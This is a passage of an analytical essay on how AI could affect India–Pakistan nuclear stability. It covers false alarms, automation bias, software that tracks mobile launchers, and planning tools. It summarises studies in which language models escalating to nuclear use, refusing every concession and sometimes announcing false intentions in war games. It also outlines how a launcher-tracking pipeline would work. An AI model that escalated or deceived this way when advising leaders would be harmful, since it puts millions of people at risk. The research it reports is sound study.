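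Chauhan's account is an inference, which he offered as one possible reason for the smoke that Pakistani media had shown over the hills. The Free Press Journal's *Satellite Images Indicate Possible Indian Missile Strike On Pakistan’s Kirana Hills* (2025) reports that the imagery analyst Damien Symon identified an impact point in a picture from June 2025, but one cannot tell from an impact point whether anyone aimed at it. The retired Indian general Dhruv Katoch accepts that India did not intend to hit the hills, but he told IANS that the weapon struck "very, very accurately", which would be strange for a munition that had run out of fuel.

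Chauhan's account also differs from what India's air force said at the time. In May 2025 Air Marshal A.K. Bharti told reporters, "we have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." Chauhan praised Bharti for rightly saying that India did not *target* the hills, which is a narrower claim than saying India did not hit them. Bharti may not have known where every munition had landed.

Pakistan "categorically" rejected Chauhan's claims. Its spokesman added that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised", according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?*. The second statement could be true even if a munition hit an empty slope. Either way, the smoke started rumours of a radiation leak.

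If Chauhan is right, Pakistani officers had good reason to misread what they saw. India was attacking air defences around a major air base, and something exploded at a place associated with nuclear weapons. Software that combined those facts could reasonably have reported an attack on a nuclear site, wrongly implying that someone had ordered it even though the facts themselves were correct.

### How often is an alarm right?

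According to Scientific American, the most worrying mistake in South Asia would be a false alarm of an incoming nuclear attack. As with the Indian army's 94 percent figure, high accuracy does not mean that most alerts are right, because real attacks are so rare.

Suppose a system examines events that might be the start of an attack, such as unidentified fast objects near the border. It raises an alert for 99 percent of real attacks, and also, wrongly, for 1 percent of harmless events. If p is the share of events that are real attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the chance that an alert is real is

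**p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]**

The table shows this calculation for 100,000 events, first in a quiet period and then in a crisis. All the figures are illustrative because neither country publishes the error rates of its warning systems.

| | Quiet: 1 event in 1,000 is real | Crisis: 1 event in 20 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Real attacks that cause an alert | 99 | 4,950 |
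| Harmless events | 99,900 | 95,000 |
| Harmless events that cause an alert | 999 | 950 |
| **Share of alerts that are real** | **9%** | **84%** |

The equipment is equally accurate in both columns, but an officer who assumes an alert is false will be right ten times out of eleven in the quiet period and wrong five times out of six in the crisis.

It is therefore reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure the chance of an attack beforehand, so leaders have to guess it from the other side's threats and troop movements. If they think one event in 20 is real when the true figure is still one in 1,000, they will put the chance that an alarm is real at 84 percent instead of 9 percent. India's threats in a crisis are meant to make an attack look likely, so they also make any false alarm in Pakistan more convincing, and Pakistan's threats have the same effect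 in India.

Crises also produce more false alarms. Crews handle live weapons more often, both sides jam radars and send decoys, and the system must classify many objects that were not included in its testing. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, only 51 percent of the crisis alerts in the example are real. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of objects. If 600 drones flew in one night, about as many as the Swiss study estimates for 8–9 May 2025, a system that mistook 1 percent of them for a more serious threat would raise six false alarms.

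A machine-learning model could include the level of tension in its calculation, so its "84 percent" would already reflect the crisis. An officer who doesn't know this may raise the figure further because the situation is tense, counting the same evidence twice.

On 9 March 2022, Pakistan's radar correctly detected an incoming missile. An alarm would have been false only in classifying the missile as an attack. Better detection would not have solved that problem, because radar cannot measure intent.

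### Would people question the machine?

The usual safeguard against false alarms is a human who checks every alert, but this works only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and psychologists were studying it well before the current generation of AI.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. Those with the computer did worse than those without it. They missed events it didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

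Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested the idea in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most experience. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

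This pattern suggests that a short course on a new warning system could make officers trust it more than they should. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it does not show that training causes overtrust. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports a more troubling result. Volunteers briefly viewed images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. They also felt more confident when it agreed, even though its responses were random.

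The task was deliberately hard, and the volunteers had no other source of information. An officer in an operations centre can telephone a radar station or look at a second screen. But in the few minutes of a missile's flight, he may have nearly as little evidence as the volunteers did. He will also know that missing a real attack would hurt his career much more than raising a false alarm.

Real accidents do not all fit this pattern. If Sharma's account of the BrahMos launch is correct, the crew mistakenly ignored an accurate warning from a machine. People who see many needless warnings learn to dismiss them. If a system raises six false alarms in a night, officers could therefore trust it too much on the first evening and ignore it by the third. The problem was different at Srinagar in 2019, where an Indian missile crew shot down an Indian helicopter without ever receiving the information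 that would have corrected them.

### Would better data fusion have recognised the strays sooner?

Saima Sial, a Pakistani analyst writing for CISS, argues that the BrahMos accident could have been catastrophic if Pakistan's early warning and air defences had been AI-driven, with the power to respond on their own. Her argument depends mostly on that power to respond, because officers could still wait, as they did in 2022, if software only recommended an interpretation. Software that fired back on its own would remove the delay in which Pakistan found out that the missile had done little harm. Neither country is known to have given software that authority.

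Warning software without that authority might have made the evening of 9 March safer. The clues that O'Donnell lists came from radar tracks, intercepted communications and surveillance of Indian forces. Data fusion could have put them on one screen within seconds. It could also have shown that the missile was flying at 40,000 feet, where radar can easily detect it, whereas an attacker would normally want a cruise missile to approach low.

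The false-alarm calculation supports this case. In the quiet period, a single alert has a 9 percent chance of being real. Suppose a second, equally accurate sensor is added, and it makes its mistakes independently of the first.

- **If both sensors raise an alert,** the chance of a real attack rises to 91 percent.
- **If the second sensor stays silent,** the chance falls back to one in 1,000, as though the first alert had never happened.

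In the crisis example, the chance would fall from 84 percent to 5 percent if the second sensor detected nothing. That would greatly help leaders with minutes to decide. The benefit disappears if the two sensors share a flaw, such as software trained on the same records.

A second sensor's failure to detect anything is also evidence against an attack only if that sensor would have detected a real one. If India is right about Ambala, Pakistan missed the first 175 kilometres of the BrahMos's flight, so its failure to see other launches was weaker evidence than it seemed. Most of the reassuring clues of March 2022 would be missing in a crisis. On the night of 9–10 May 2025, Indian forces were on alert, Indian radio traffic was heavy and other missiles were in the air. A stray missile would have looked like part of the attack, and a good fusion program would have classified it that way.

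The Kirana Hills case is somewhat more favourable to fusion. A loitering munition that circles for two hours and then glides into a hillside moves differently from a cruise missile aimed at a bunker. A system that had tracked the munition's whole flight could have shown Pakistani officers that the explosion probably came from a stray. But the munition is small and slow, it would have been one of many around Sargodha that night, and India was sending them there to destroy the radars that might have tracked them.

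Better tracking could also help the country that makes the mistake. The BrahMos spent at least three minutes over India. If India's air-defence network had followed the missile to the border, Delhi would have known within minutes that it was heading into Pakistan. The men inside the launcher knew even sooner that it was an accident. India could have told Islamabad this by telephone, more reliably than any Pakistani software could have.

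## Could AI help one side find the other's nuclear weapons?

In March 2022 Pakistan could wait to see where the stray Indian BrahMos landed, because one cruise missile could not destroy its nuclear forces. Waiting would be much harder if Pakistani commanders believed that India had located most of their launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, partly because no attacker knows where all the other side's launchers and submarines are, but that AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

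### Why the fear matters more than the odds

A country planning a counterforce attack has to destroy almost every nuclear weapon that could reach it, so a 10 percent chance of complete success is a strong reason not to try. The same 10 percent is alarming to the country under threat, because its leaders could lose their only means of nuclear retaliation in one night. They also have to guess the real figure from the other side's satellites, drones and public claims, including the Indian army's claim to locate Pakistani equipment with 94 percent accuracy.

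This fear gives Pakistan a reason to disperse its launchers before India could attack. Launchers are easiest to hit in their garrisons, and Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that tracking them matters only once the defender is on alert. But Pakistan stores its warheads apart from the launchers, so a full dispersal would mean assembling weapons and driving them around a country where militants might try to steal them. Indian analysts could also mistake these movements for preparations to fire.

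Leaders who expect an attack on their headquarters also have a reason to let field commanders who lose contact decide for themselves whether to launch nuclear weapons. Destroying the headquarters would then no longer prevent retaliation. But more people could start a nuclear war by mistake, for example if a commander took a jammed radio to mean that the headquarters had been destroyed.

A government may decide to use its nuclear weapons before an attack destroys them. The other side can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike even earlier. This can happen even if neither government thinks a disarming strike is likely to succeed.

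### Is India drawn towards counterforce?

Clary and Narang (2019), in *India's Counterforce Temptations*, argue that Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons have made counterforce, or strikes on an enemy's nuclear weapons, attractive to India. If Pakistan used a battlefield weapon against Indian troops on Pakistani soil, India's doctrine commits India to massive retaliation. Outsiders usually take this to mean attacks on cities, but many doubt that an Indian prime minister would kill millions of civilians in response. If India replied with one or two small weapons instead, Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and could destroy Indian cities next. A third option is to attack those long-range weapons, perhaps several dozen of them, all at once, which would count as massive retaliation without targeting cities.

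Fearing this, Pakistan would have reason to fire everything first, and India would then want to strike before Pakistan did. Clary and Narang think this pressure explains why some former Indian officials have argued for pre-emption despite the policy of no first use. The most explicit of them is B.S. Nagal, a retired general who once headed India's Strategic Forces Command. He wrote that a first-use policy would require India to detect, identify, track and destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons in real time, by day or night and in any weather.

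Clary and Narang also point to improvements in India's surveillance and weapons. The resolution of its best imaging satellites improved from about six metres in 2003 to 0.65 metres in 2018. Over the same period, the range of its best drones grew from 300 to 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach almost any part of Pakistan. India also acquired more accurate missiles and began building missile defences. Clary and Narang conclude that India still had only a modest chance of disarming Pakistan, but that suspicion of such a plan was dangerous in itself.

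Rajagopalan (2020), in *India and Counterforce*, rejects this reading. He observes that retired officers who urge India to change its doctrine imply that it has not changed. Clary and Narang quote Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, on the doctrine's flexibility, but Menon has repeatedly defended no first use. They also wrote that the government had refused to deny a shift, but Rajagopalan shows that two ministries reaffirmed the existing policy after a defence minister questioned it in 2016, and he counts at least 20 official restatements in ten years. The Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi also argued in The Diplomat that India's basic philosophy of deterrence had not changed.

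Rajagopalan has other explanations for the hardware. India launched one radar satellite early, after the 2008 Mumbai attack, to watch for terrorists. Its weapons scientists gain prestige from accurate missiles whether or not the government has a use for them. Above all, he thinks India's arsenal is too small for such an attack. An attacker would want at least two missiles for each target, so by one of his estimates India would need 174 medium- and long-range missiles to attack Pakistan and still deter China. At the time it had about 60 land-based nuclear missiles of all ranges. In Kristensen and Korda's 2026 estimates, India is still well short, with 88 land-based launchers to Pakistan's 126.

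Rajagopalan is convincing about declared policy, and his arithmetic is a serious obstacle to a nuclear first strike, but it is less decisive against a conventional one. Clary and Narang thought India would have to use nuclear weapons, partly because enough conventional ones would be too expensive, and partly because only a nuclear blast could make up for not knowing exactly where a launcher was. Better tracking would weaken the second reason. A conventional BrahMos can destroy a launcher if it hits the right spot, and firing one would not break India's pledge. Vijay Shankar, another former head of the Strategic Forces Command, has argued that conventional weapons would be enough for such strikes. AI could therefore make a disarming attack look possible without any change in India's nuclear doctrine.

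Pakistani writers already describe Indian AI as a threat to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, Mirza and Mujahid (2025) say that India has placed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with Pakistan and China, and that its new drone swarms could attack nuclear delivery vehicles. The article is better evidence of Pakistani fears than of Indian capabilities. A drone that can destroy a lorry can certainly destroy a missile launcher, but that does not show that India could find the launchers.

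### How software could track a launcher

Neither country has published an account of using AI to follow the other's nuclear launchers. With equipment that already exists, an attempt would probably work like this:

1. **Mapping.** Analysts use years of satellite images to list garrisons, storage sites, suitable roads and likely hiding places.
2. **Reading radar images.** Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud. An image with one-metre resolution can show whether a launcher is at a known site. Software compares each new image with earlier ones and flags any vehicle that has appeared or gone.
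3. **Pattern-of-life analysis.** A model learns a garrison's routine, such as when fuel lorries arrive and how many escorts leave for an exercise, and flags departures from it.
4. **Fusion with intercepted signals.** If a military radio transmits from a wood just after several heavy vehicles leave a nearby base, the software can connect the two events.
5. **Following the vehicle.** A drone's radar picks out moving vehicles over a wide area. A second radar mode then makes a detailed image of one of them while it is still moving, which helps to separate a launcher from an ordinary lorry.

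People can do most of this analysis too, but not for thousands of images a day. Two American scholars, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argue that robotics and AI could allow real-time tracking of nuclear forces and make counterforce strikes more plausible, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). If countries with mobile missiles believed this, they would lose confidence that the missiles could survive an attack.

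The last step, continuous tracking, would be the hardest for India. A satellite passes over too quickly, so India would need a drone that can stay above Pakistan for hours. Clary and Narang thought that only Pakistani fighters and a few Chinese-made missile systems threatened India's best drones, but Pakistan would have strong reason to use both against a drone circling a nuclear garrison.

Pakistan can also use decoys to make its launchers harder for the software to identify. A launcher is basically a modified tractor-trailer, so decoys are cheap. If Pakistan mixed 100 convincing decoys with 50 real launchers, India would have 150 targets to hit instead of 50. The software could also mistake ordinary lorries for launchers, which would add more false targets.

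Tunnels cause a different problem because satellite images can show the digging and the entrances, but not whether a tunnel holds thirty launchers or none. India might have to use several weapons on an empty tunnel. But collapsing the entrances to a full one could trap everything inside.

The American-led air forces in the 1991 Gulf War flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Crews believed they had destroyed about 80, but they probably destroyed none, and had instead hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel tankers. India has probably studied Pakistan's likely launch sites for decades, which the Americans had not done in Iraq. Even so, the Gulf War shows that attackers can greatly overcount the launchers they destroy, and software trained on wrongly labelled strikes would repeat that error.

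### How far can a launcher go in an hour?

A launcher that drives away at speed v after someone sees it could be anywhere within a circle of radius v × t after a time t. The area to search is

**A = π(vt)²**

At 40 kilometres an hour, the area grows like this:

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km |
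| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 sq km |
| 3 hours | 120 km | 45,000 sq km |

The circle is an upper limit on the search area. A heavy launcher needs firm ground, so rivers, hills and the limits of the road network rule out much of that area. The launcher can also stop under a bridge or in a shed, where it would be hidden from satellites.

The area to be searched grows with the square of the time since the image was taken, so reading images quickly is valuable. If analysts take an hour to notice a launcher in an image and software takes five minutes, the search area shrinks by a factor of 144. But a BrahMos would need about another five minutes to fly 300 kilometres, and by then the launcher could be anywhere within 140 square kilometres. An attacker would have to track the launcher until the missile arrived and send the missile corrections in flight. Software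 cannot fill gaps in satellite or drone coverage.

### What are the chances of destroying every launcher?

Suppose an attacker must destroy 50 Pakistani launchers and has a 94 percent chance of destroying each one. This figure comes from the Indian army's accuracy claim and is only an illustration, because nobody has published a real probability of destroying a Pakistani nuclear launcher. If success against one launcher does not affect the chance of success against another, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. On average, 50 × 0.06 = 3 launchers would survive.

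| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.94 | 5% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 0.05 |

Even a 0.94 chance of destroying a launcher is demanding. An attacker only just achieves this by succeeding 98 percent of the time at each of three steps: finding the launcher, reaching it before it moves and having a weapon that works. Firing a second missile helps if the first malfunctions, but not if both are aimed at a decoy.

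The chance of destroying every launcher also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In an extreme case, the attacker's information might be either entirely right or entirely wrong, giving it a 94 percent chance of destroying all 50 launchers and a 6 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be three, but the chance of complete success would be 94 percent instead of 5. Real errors would be partly linked, because launchers that use the same camouflage can fool the same software in the same way. Neither government could know beforehand how closely the errors were linked, so an optimistic Indian adviser and a frightened Pakistani one could each defend a high estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

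### What happened to Iran's launchers

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides the best recent evidence on hunting mobile launchers. CEPA, an American think tank, says earlier efforts in Iraq achieved little, and Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first to destroy launchers in large numbers. In 2026 Israel's air force said it alone had destroyed more than 300 launchers. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* attributes much of the success to intelligence on launcher bases that the attackers gathered before the war.

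The hunt then slowed. In mid-March Israeli officials estimated that Iran had lost about two-thirds of its launchers, almost the same share as a week earlier despite continued bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). In early April Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that US intelligence thought about half the launchers were intact, while Israel estimated that 20 to 25 percent still worked. Much of the difference came from launchers trapped underground, which Israel left out and the US figure may have included.

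By early May a US official estimated that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar number of mobile launchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) adds that Iran had reopened almost all its underground stores. Iran had clearly dug out some launchers, but the estimates may have used different methods, so a quarter of its launchers did not necessarily reappear in a month. President Trump said Iran had 18 or 19 percent of its missiles left, while the same official estimated about 70 percent. In November Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* (2026) reported an estimate close to the prewar stockpile, though it counts missiles, not launchers.

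In a conventional campaign, burying a launcher works as long as it stays buried. By 19 March the Pentagon was reporting that Iran's missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent. A nuclear disarming strike must meet a much stricter standard, because a country that digs out one launcher a week later can still destroy a city. The campaign failed by that standard, even after five weeks of bombing by two of the world's most capable air forces. US forces used AI to help select targets, but the published counts do not show how much it helped find launchers.

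India would face harder conditions in some ways than Israel did over Iran. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Israel overwhelmed Iran's air defences in 2025, which allowed it to operate over the country. The White House claimed the same dominance in 2026. India's crewed aircraft apparently stayed out of Pakistani airspace in May 2025. Pakistan's launchers could also stay hidden and silent until needed, whereas Iran revealed many of its own by firing them. In India's favour, Pakistan is about half the size of Iran, and many of its bases are near the border.

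The war may make nuclear states more nervous even though so many launchers survived. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) predicts that North Korea will build more launchers and decoys and perhaps disperse them earlier in a crisis, which its opponents could see as escalation. Pakistan has similar reasons to take these steps. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) says that militaries increasingly respond to constant surveillance with mobility, dispersion and deception. It also warns that conventional strikes could reach sites connected to Pakistan's deterrent much earlier than in past crises.

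### How each side hedges

Submarines are the obvious alternative if an enemy can find launchers on land, and India, with three ballistic-missile submarines, is well ahead of Pakistan. Pakistan tested the Babur-3, a nuclear-capable cruise missile for submarines, in 2017 but has not put it into service. Its stated range of 450 kilometres is too short to reach a major Indian city from Pakistani waters, so a submarine would have to leave the protection of those waters to attack one. Most of Pakistan's submarines would be in port at the start of a crisis. Clary and Narang warn that this would tempt India to attack them early, and that the submarines' conventional role would make them legitimate targets in an ordinary naval war.

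India's sealed-canister missiles are also harder to destroy on the ground because they can leave their bases and fire within minutes. But they probably already carry their warheads, so Pakistan loses the warning it might once have had from seeing crews attach them, and better image-reading software would not restore it.

Pakistan can also disperse its nuclear-capable aircraft in a crisis. Clary and Narang counted only four airfields that normally hosted these planes, but at least 35 runways long enough for them to use. India might need nearly 100 warheads to be confident of destroying all the planes, unless it knew where almost every one was.

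Missile defence matters most after a first strike, when an attacker would need to stop only the few missiles that survived. India has Russian S-400 interceptors and has developed its own system, whose designers once claimed a 99.8 percent success rate that Clary and Narang find hard to believe. Rajagopalan argues that the Indian system's real purpose is to protect the leaders in Delhi so that they can order retaliation, and that it would cover one or two other cities at most. Pakistan could aim its surviving missiles elsewhere. Even over a defended city, if interceptors had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of three incoming missiles, they would have only about a 50 percent chance of stopping all three.

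Pakistan developed the Ababeel, a missile that can carry several warheads, to get past India's missile defences, and tested it in 2017. Several warheads are harder to intercept than one, but putting them on one missile lets India destroy them all by hitting a single launcher. This gives India a stronger reason to find the missile before launch.

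## Would AI planning tools push commanders toward escalation?

India war-gamed Pakistan's likely retaliation before its first strikes of May 2025, as Shrivastav reports in *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (2026). Planning software could simulate that retaliation thousands of times. The stated purposes of the Indian military's agreement with the AI company Sarvam include decision support, but neither country has said it used software to choose between courses of action in 2025. Most of the evidence about what such tools would advise therefore comes from simulations and from American experience in the 2026 war against Iran.

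### How software ranks a commander's options

A decision-support system for planning would typically work in four steps:

1. It takes in the current picture, including the position of both sides' forces, the commander's aim and any limits, such as a list of forbidden targets.
2. It generates courses of action, each with its own targets, weapons and timing.
3. It predicts how the enemy might reply to each one and how likely each reply is.
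4. It ranks the options by how well their expected results serve the aim.

The ranking can come from a simple sum:

**Score of an option = the sum, over all possible replies, of (chance of the reply × value of the outcome)**

The software estimates how likely each outcome is, but the value it gives each outcome depends on the aim someone has set for it. Suppose Pakistan has just struck India, and an Indian planning tool compares three responses. All the figures in this example are invented.

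| India's response | Pakistan stops | Pakistan replies at a similar level | Pakistan escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a ceasefire | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Strike two radars | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Strike five air bases | 45% | 20% | 35% |

The same predictions can produce different rankings, depending on the aim. The ceasefire offer ranks first if the aim is to avoid escalation, but striking the air bases ranks first if the aim is for India to strike last, because a ceasefire now would leave Pakistan with the last strike. A language model can make the influence of the aim harder to notice, because it can write a ranked list with persuasive reasons without showing a calculation.

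### The last strike as an objective

India had this aim in 2025. Anil Chauhan later said that the armed forces had laid down an "escalation matrix". One principle was that India would always deliver "the last strike or the winning note", according to Brut's *Operation Sindoor* (2026). India has not published the matrix, and there is no sign that any software contained it. But a staff officer could easily type such a principle into a planning tool as an instruction.

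Chauhan's account of 10 May shows how people applied it. After Pakistan asked to talk, the air chief asked him whether to go ahead with the strike on Sargodha. Chauhan said yes and asked for two more targets.

In PTI's *We dominated escalation matrix on all 4 days of conflict* (2026), Chauhan also warns against long wars and says that a country needs clear objectives and an exit strategy. A commander can judge when ending the war matters more than striking last, but software can weigh these aims against each other only if someone has given it both.

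Pakistan has a similar policy, "quid pro quo plus". Dawn defines it as retaliation that exceeds the provocation in scale or severity, and reports that an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command reaffirmed it in October 2025. Dawn's *Regional Tension* describes a milder version, in which Pakistan retaliates slightly more than proportionately while keeping escalation under control. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, a Pakistani view of deterrence, says Pakistan's deterrent will be judged partly by its capacity to deny India "escalation dominance", the ability to hold the advantage at each level of fighting.

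If each country's planning tool pursued its own side's aim, the exchange of strikes could continue indefinitely. Suppose India's first strike has a size of 100, Pakistan always replies with a strike 20 percent larger, and India always matches Pakistan's last strike. Pakistan's first four replies would be 120, 144, 173 and 207, the last more than double India's first strike. Because both rules require a reply to every strike, neither would end the exchange.

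In reality, leaders could overrule the tools, missiles could run out, or foreign governments could step in. The two sides might also disagree about who had come out ahead, which probably helped in 2025. Pakistan apparently thought its strikes had succeeded, and Chauhan says that on about 12 May it was still looking for satellite images to prove this. Software that assessed damage quickly and accurately could have removed that useful uncertainty.

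Setting a time for a ceasefire can also encourage strikes just before it begins. On 10 May the two militaries agreed at about 3.30 pm to stop firing at 5 pm. If both had been using tools designed to ensure their side struck last, each tool might have recommended firing just before 5 pm and predicted that the other side would do the same.

### When language models play the leaders

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. These models are now several generations old.

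In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis loosely based on the Cold War. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who took more risks. The scenarios included a threatened alliance, a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a regime fighting for survival.

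On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action. The announcement could be a lie. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was told. Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

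| Highest level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages come from only 14 plays per model, including games against itself, so the bottom row represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while in both GPT-5.2 games a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. The scale ranks a strategic nuclear threat above the use of tactical nuclear weapons, so the top row may include games in which a model only threatened to fire.

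GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game and won six of its eight matches against them. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the end and wrongly took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

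Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes whose aftermath Payne could observe.

The game may have encouraged some of this aggression. Every match had a winner, most ended in a knockout, and in at least one scenario a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story, because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios. No humans played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly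 more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

Payne's models made decisions that took effect immediately, whereas a staff officer using a planning tool would ask for several options, question them and pass some to a commander. His win rates are therefore of little use in judging that kind of work. The models' refusal to concede is more relevant, because a planning tool with the same tendency might rank a concession last or give weak arguments for it. The deadline result also suggests that an officer who tells the tool "the cabinet meets in two hours" might get more aggressive advice than one who asks the same question without a time limit, though Payne did not test that wording.

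Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, overstate Payne's result when they say that no model chose de-escalation under acute pressure, since some did reduce the violence. Their concern about repeated war-gaming is stronger. If software recommends a pre-emptive strike in six out of ten simulations, they argue, that figure may influence planners in a real crisis. But it measures only how often one model, given one description, recommended pre-emption, not how often pre-emption would work.

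### When language models advise the leaders

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a way that was closer to how a staff officer would use such a tool. The researchers told each model that it was "an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and asked it to recommend one action. Two experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios based on research into past crises, each with five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers used each of the nine nuclear-armed states as the decision-maker, and asked eight models every question five times with the answers in random order.

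In one of these scenarios, which resembles a danger in South Asia, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model must advise on the response. In the published example, China attacks the United States, and Gemini recommended a nuclear threat. Its stated reasons were that a nuclear strike would be disproportionate, while conventional escalation might not show how seriously the United States took the losses.

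Across all the escalation scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in about 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. The advice also varied with which country was asking.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use, advising India | Nuclear threat or use, advising Pakistan | Same answer all five times, all countries |
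|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 16% | 35% | 31% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT | 14% | 22% | 47% |
| Qwen | 14% | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini | 9% | 17% | 72% |
| Claude | 9% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama | 7% | 14% | 36% |
| ERNIE | 6% | 9% | 49% |
| **All models** | **11%** | **20%** | **43%** |

All eight models recommended nuclear options more often to Pakistan than to India. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use and the models may have been reflecting its doctrine. In a sample of the answers, they found reasoning based on each state's declared policies. But a model that reflects Pakistan's public threats could advise a Pakistani planner to carry them out, even though Pakistan may have made them to avoid having to do so.

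The inconsistency is more worrying for a military user. For 24 percent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked once would see one confident answer and wouldn't know that the next attempt might contradict it. Asking five times would expose the disagreement, but consistent answers would not necessarily be good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

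Wording had a smaller effect than the choice of country. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Forcing a model to choose one of five answers makes this test less realistic, because a real officer could ask for a combination of options, request more information or challenge the reasoning. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across the whole sample, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined or qualified existing options, such as pairing diplomacy with pressure. The benchmark also had no human answers for comparison. Neither the benchmark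 nor Payne's study tested a Sarvam model or the Indian army's own.

### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter tested two changes that an ordinary user could make. They reused Rivera's game of eight countries and 27 actions, starting from a peaceful situation, and had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries. They chose it partly because its developer had done less to make it avoid harmful answers, so they expected it to be harder to restrain.

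One change lowered the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. The other added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions, either background on escalation or something to consider before acting. The researchers ran each version ten times and scored every action, from −2 for a peaceful one to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
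|---|---|---|
| Original, at temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
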